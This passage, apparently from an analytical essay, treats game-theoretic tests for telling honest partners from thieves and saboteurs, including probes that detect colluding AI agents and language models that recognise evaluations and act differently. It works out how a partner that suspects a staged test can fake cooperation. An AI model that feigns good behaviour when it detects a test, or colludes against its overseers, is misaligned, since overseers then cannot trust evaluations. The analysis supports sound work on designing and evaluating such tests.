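The probes did much better in a test where the colluders' goal came from additional training and no prompt mentioned collusion. They ranked a colluder above an honest agent 99.5 percent of the time, though Mohsin and Rahman caution that the probes may have detected some other trace of that training.

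## Testing whether cooperation survives a change of incentives

If an honest partner and a thief behave alike in one situation, the defender can't tell them apart by watching them longer there. The defender needs a separating test, which changes the situation so that an honest partner still cooperates but a self-interested one does not. The defender can do this by increasing what the partner gives up by cooperating or by reducing the partner's later gain from it.

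In terms of the counterfactual score, the defender is looking for conditions under which the self-interested stand-in would withhold, so that sharing earns credit.

### Making access uncertain

Suppose the defender in the access game announces before round 1 that a partner that shares twice will get access only with probability r. The thief still loses 2 by sharing but now steals 6 only with probability r, so its plan is worth 6r − 2, which is positive only if r is above 1/3. Below that, the thief withholds, while an honest partner still shares because access is not its reason for sharing. At r = 0.3, the thief's plan is worth −0.2, so a partner that shares is not a thief.

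The defender needs only an upper bound on what a theft would be worth to the partner. If that bound is g, any r below 2/g is low enough. For a theft worth up to 10, the defender would have to keep r below 0.2.

However, a thief that has already shared once has only 1 more to lose, so it will share again if r is above 1/6. At r = 0.3, the test is therefore the first act of sharing, which earns 3 points against the stand-in, while the second earns none. The defender also shouldn't let a partner that lost the draw enter another by sharing one more report. If the partner could repeat this until it won, the thief's plan would be worth 1.67 and it would share after all.

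The defender must also be bound by the result of the draw. Once a partner has passed, the defender believes it is honest and would rather give it access for certain. A thief that expects this will share, which is why some thieves still shared in the earlier equilibrium, where nothing bound the defender. A third party could bind the defender by running the draw.

If the partner is honest, a defender using the test loses the 3 it would have received in round 3 with probability 1 − r. At r = 0.3, the average loss is 2.1, so the defender gets 6.9 instead of 9. If the partner is honest with probability p and otherwise a thief, the defender gets an average of 6.9p with the test and 9p − 4(1 − p) with automatic access. Automatic access is therefore better when p is above about 0.66. A defender that is 90 percent sure its partner is honest would get an average of 7.7 without the test and 6.2 with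 it.

A saboteur may still pass. It gains nothing material by destroying the server, but if it values the damage as much as a gain of 20, its plan is worth 20r − 2 to it, or 4 at r = 0.3. The defender would have to lower r below 0.1 to deter it, and can't tell from market prices how much a saboteur values damage.

The test can even raise the proportion of saboteurs among the partners that share. With the earlier starting beliefs (honest partner 0.5, thief 0.2, saboteur 0.1, withholder 0.2), one in eight partners that share is a saboteur if access is automatic. At r = 0.3, the thieves stop sharing, and the proportion rises to one in six. The defender would then still lose 0.83 on average each time it grants access in round 3, because a saboteur does so much more harm than an honest partner does good.

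### Costly signals between states

States face a similar problem when they judge each other's intentions. In the security dilemma, a state that does not want to attack may arm itself out of fear, and its neighbours may then arm in response. Andrew Kydd modelled how peaceful states might escape this dilemma by taking risks that a hostile state would not take, such as cutting their armies. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out his model and tests it in the laboratory.

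In each of two rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. Both get 0 if both defect, and a player that cooperates while the other defects gets −1. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it defects while the other cooperates. These two payoffs are swapped for a hostile player. First-round payoffs are multiplied by α. Let t be the probability that the other player is benign.

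Suppose benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect, and benign players then cooperate only with those who cooperated. A hostile player that pretends to be benign gives up α in the first round, whatever the other player does, for a chance t of gaining 2 in the second. Pretending leaves it worse off on average if α is greater than 2t.

For a benign player, cooperating in the first round is better than defecting by α if the other is benign and worse by α if the other is hostile. It also brings a chance t of gaining 2 in the second round. Cooperation is therefore worth the risk if αt − α(1 − t) + 2t is positive. When t is below one half, the two types separate if:

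2t < α < 2t ÷ (1 − 2t)

If t is 1/3, the first round has to count between 0.67 and 2 times as much as the second. Kydd's central result is that a suitable α exists for any positive t, so benign states can reassure each other however little they trust each other at first. But at t = 0.1 the range is only 0.2 to 0.25, so the players would have to judge the stakes and each other's payoffs very accurately.

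"Offensive realists", who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that such signals work in practice. They argue that a signal will be either too risky for a benign state to send or easy enough for a hostile state to fake. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, mostly students, play the game for money in random pairs.

The results partly supported each side. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate. Benign players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. But when each player had only a one-third chance of being benign, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even after intermediate stakes. A partner that fails such a test may therefore be benign but afraid.

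A patient adversary may also accept the loss to pass the test. Haynes (2019), in *A Question of Costliness*, gives the example of Germany under Wilhelm II. From 1890, his government wanted colonies and a fleet that could challenge Britain's, but it concealed these aims for seven years and stayed on good terms with Britain. Haynes argues that it changed course in 1897 partly because the rise of the Social Democrats at home meant it needed quick successes abroad.

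In Kydd's model, patience matters most when trust is low. If trust (t) is 0.1 and a hostile player gives the second round over 25 percent more weight than a benign player does, no first-round stakes can separate them. At t = 1/3, separation becomes impossible only if the hostile player gives the second round more than three times as much weight. The defender may not know how patient its partner is, and Haynes points out that this makes it harder to tell how costly a signal was. He finds that impatience can make signals more credible, because an impatient hostile state is less willing to bear the short-term cost of pretending. Under other conditions, he finds that impatience leads benign states to hedge.

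### Starting with small stakes

The defender can also start with little at stake and raise the stakes as long as the partner behaves well. Joel Watson modelled this in 1999 and 2002 with a single bad type, and *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) extends it to a range of bad types. In each period, the defender chooses a level of trust between 0 and 1. If the partner cooperates, both gain an amount equal to that level. If the partner betrays the defender, the relationship ends, the defender takes a loss, and the partner gains x times that level, where only the partner knows x.

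Let δ be the weight of a payoff one period later. Cooperating forever at full trust is worth 1/(1 − δ), so a partner whose x is higher will eventually betray. At δ = 0.905, this value is about 10.5. The defender wants these bad types to betray early, while they can do little damage.

A bad type that betrays now gets x times the current level. If it waits one period, it gets the current level plus δx times the next one. When trust grows at a steady rate, it therefore betrays immediately if:

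Next level ÷ current level < (x − 1) ÷ (δx)

In one example from the paper, x ranges from about 11.5 to 30 among the bad types. They all betray immediately if trust grows by less than 0.9 percent per period, and all wait until it stops growing if it grows by more than 6.8 percent. Hua and Watson show one equilibrium in which every bad type betrays in period 1, and another, with the same types, in which none betrays before period 30. Twenty-nine periods of good behaviour therefore rule out a bad type in the first equilibrium but are no evidence against one in the second.

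The defender again has trouble keeping to its plan, because once all the bad types have revealed themselves, it wants to move straight to full trust. A bad type that foresees this will wait to betray. Hua and Watson therefore look for plans that the defender would never want to revise. Under these plans, the most tempted types betray first and trust rises gradually to its maximum. Cooperation with good types is possible however rare they are, but the defender has to start with less trust when there are fewer of them. In one case, trust starts at about 30 percent of the maximum if a third of partners are good, and at 17 percent if a fifth are.

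In the access game, the defender could start small by giving a partner access to a fraction s of the data in round 3 and to all of it after one more report. A thief can steal the fraction for a payoff of 6s, or share once more and then steal everything, for a total of 5. It steals early only if s is above 5/6, which puts most of the data at risk. If the thief thinks there is only an even chance that the relationship will last another round, waiting is worth 2, and the defender can expose the thief by risking little more than a third of the data. Small stakes are therefore a good test only when the thief doubts that the relationship will last.

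Extending trust gradually can also be wasteful. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) compared experiments in which a sender could choose no, low, medium or high trust with a version that offered only no trust or high trust. In the basic game, low trust risked a loss of 4 for a gain of 8, while high trust risked 24 for a gain of 32. The gradual version gave higher joint payoffs in only one of four such comparisons, where some computerised partners always defaulted and trust brought the sender a relatively low return. In the other three, most senders would trust fully in the simpler version, so small steps brought no benefit or lowered joint payoffs. As with the lottery for access, testing is worthwhile when the defender has good reason to be suspicious.

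### Raising the cost of helping

Someone may volunteer at a charity only to impress a date. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) suggest sending the date to work elsewhere, or making the shifts longer, and seeing whether the volunteer keeps coming. Even a sincere volunteer will stop at some point, but longer shifts should deter them less. Because some people persist at everything, the researchers set two conditions for judging one agent to be more moral than another. The first agent must be less deterred by added burdens when the behaviour is morally relevant, and it must still respond sensibly to them when the behaviour is morally neutral.

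The researchers applied the first criterion to AI agents in a simulated orchard. A tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat all of it. A short agent can reach only the shrubs, succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts, and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent helps by picking a yellow fruit that the short one has tried and failed to get, then dropping it for the short one to eat. To make helping a greater sacrifice, they put a desert between the yellow fruit and the red, so that the tall agent had to spend time walking where there was nothing to eat.

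They trained three tall agents, A, B and C, with a penalty for getting too far ahead of the short agent:

Reward = own reward − β × (own recent reward − short agent's recent reward, if positive)

The weight β was 0.75 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. Deserts were up to 15 units wide in training and up to 20 in the tests. A consistently helped more than B as the desert widened, and C stopped helping once the cost rose.

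Mao and colleagues say that this does not yet support any conclusion about the agents' moral cognition, because they did not test the second criterion. The agents may simply have been inflexible. The researchers think the tall agents would probably have behaved the same way if the short one had not been there. The results also come from just three agents whose concern for the other was built into their rewards, and none of them could gain by pretending to care. Malenfant later ran a similar test on language models by varying how much they had to give up to help.

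If a partner does have a reason to pretend, increasing the penalty for sharing may fail to reveal it where reducing the reward for pretending works. Suppose access is certain again, and each report lowers the partner's payoff by k. The thief stops sharing when 2k exceeds the 6 it hopes to steal. An honest partner that values the defender's gain of 3 as much as its own stops when k exceeds 3. Both have the same limit, so varying k can't distinguish them. If access has probability r, the thief's limit drops to 3r, while the honest partner's stays at 3.

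### When the agent recognises the test

Researchers often test the cooperativeness of language models by having them play classic games. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that more experiments of this kind will not reliably show how advanced agents behave in the real world. The games are too simple to generalise from, but in complex games it is hard to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Models also respond to irrelevant changes in wording, and their training data probably includes the prisoner's dilemma. An agent may also cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its goals, though the evidence cited for this is from a 2024 study and, according to the proposal, agents are likely to become more strategic.

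The Cooperative AI Foundation's last objection is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. It has no experiments of its own on this, but it cites five papers from 2024 and 2025, including *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. It considers the risk especially high in staged scenarios that look nothing like the models' usual work.

The proposed alternative is to study the separate properties that make up cooperative behaviour. Researchers would find out how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, and measure how strongly a given agent has it. These properties include altruism, spite, patience, keeping commitments at a cost, and deception. Many of them can be either a capability (what an agent is able to do) or a propensity (what it tends to do), since an agent that can deceive, for example, may rarely do so.

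For the access game, this would mean measuring a partner's altruism, spite and patience in many different tasks, then using the results to predict what it would do with access. Measuring spite would be particularly useful because the lottery doesn't reliably detect a saboteur. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that the prediction could be wrong if the list of properties left out an important one or defined one badly, so it would keep simulated dilemmas as a check. It also warns that current models' propensities mostly reflect training to be helpful and harmless, and may reveal little about future agents trained for other purposes.

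Measuring properties separately doesn't remove the problem of recognition, since an agent that hides its spite in a dilemma can also hide it in a questionnaire. Any incentive test depends on what the agent thinks will follow if it passes. Suppose the defender announces r = 0.3, but the thief suspects that the draw is only a test and that a partner that passes will get access for certain. If the thief gives this a probability m, its plan is worth:

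−2 + 6 × [m + 0.3(1 − m)]

This is positive once m exceeds about 0.05, so even a slight suspicion makes the thief share. The defender can leave a wider margin by lowering r to 0.1. The thief then shares only if m is above 0.26, but the defender loses another 0.6 on average with an honest partner.

Evaluators can also disguise the test. The Cooperative AI Foundation thinks this is easier, at least in some cases, with tasks that measure a single property than with whole staged dilemmas. Measuring the same property with many different tasks also makes it less likely that one familiar game or wording explains the result. With either method, a capable model may still notice that it is being tested.

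The defender can also make the stakes real, so that the test no longer depends on secrecy. The thief in the access game knows about the lottery and still withholds, provided it believes the announced odds, because sharing would leave it worse off on average. A company likewise loses something when it gives up valuable data. It is less clear what a language model would lose by cooperating in a test, especially if it expects good behaviour there to bring it more freedom later.
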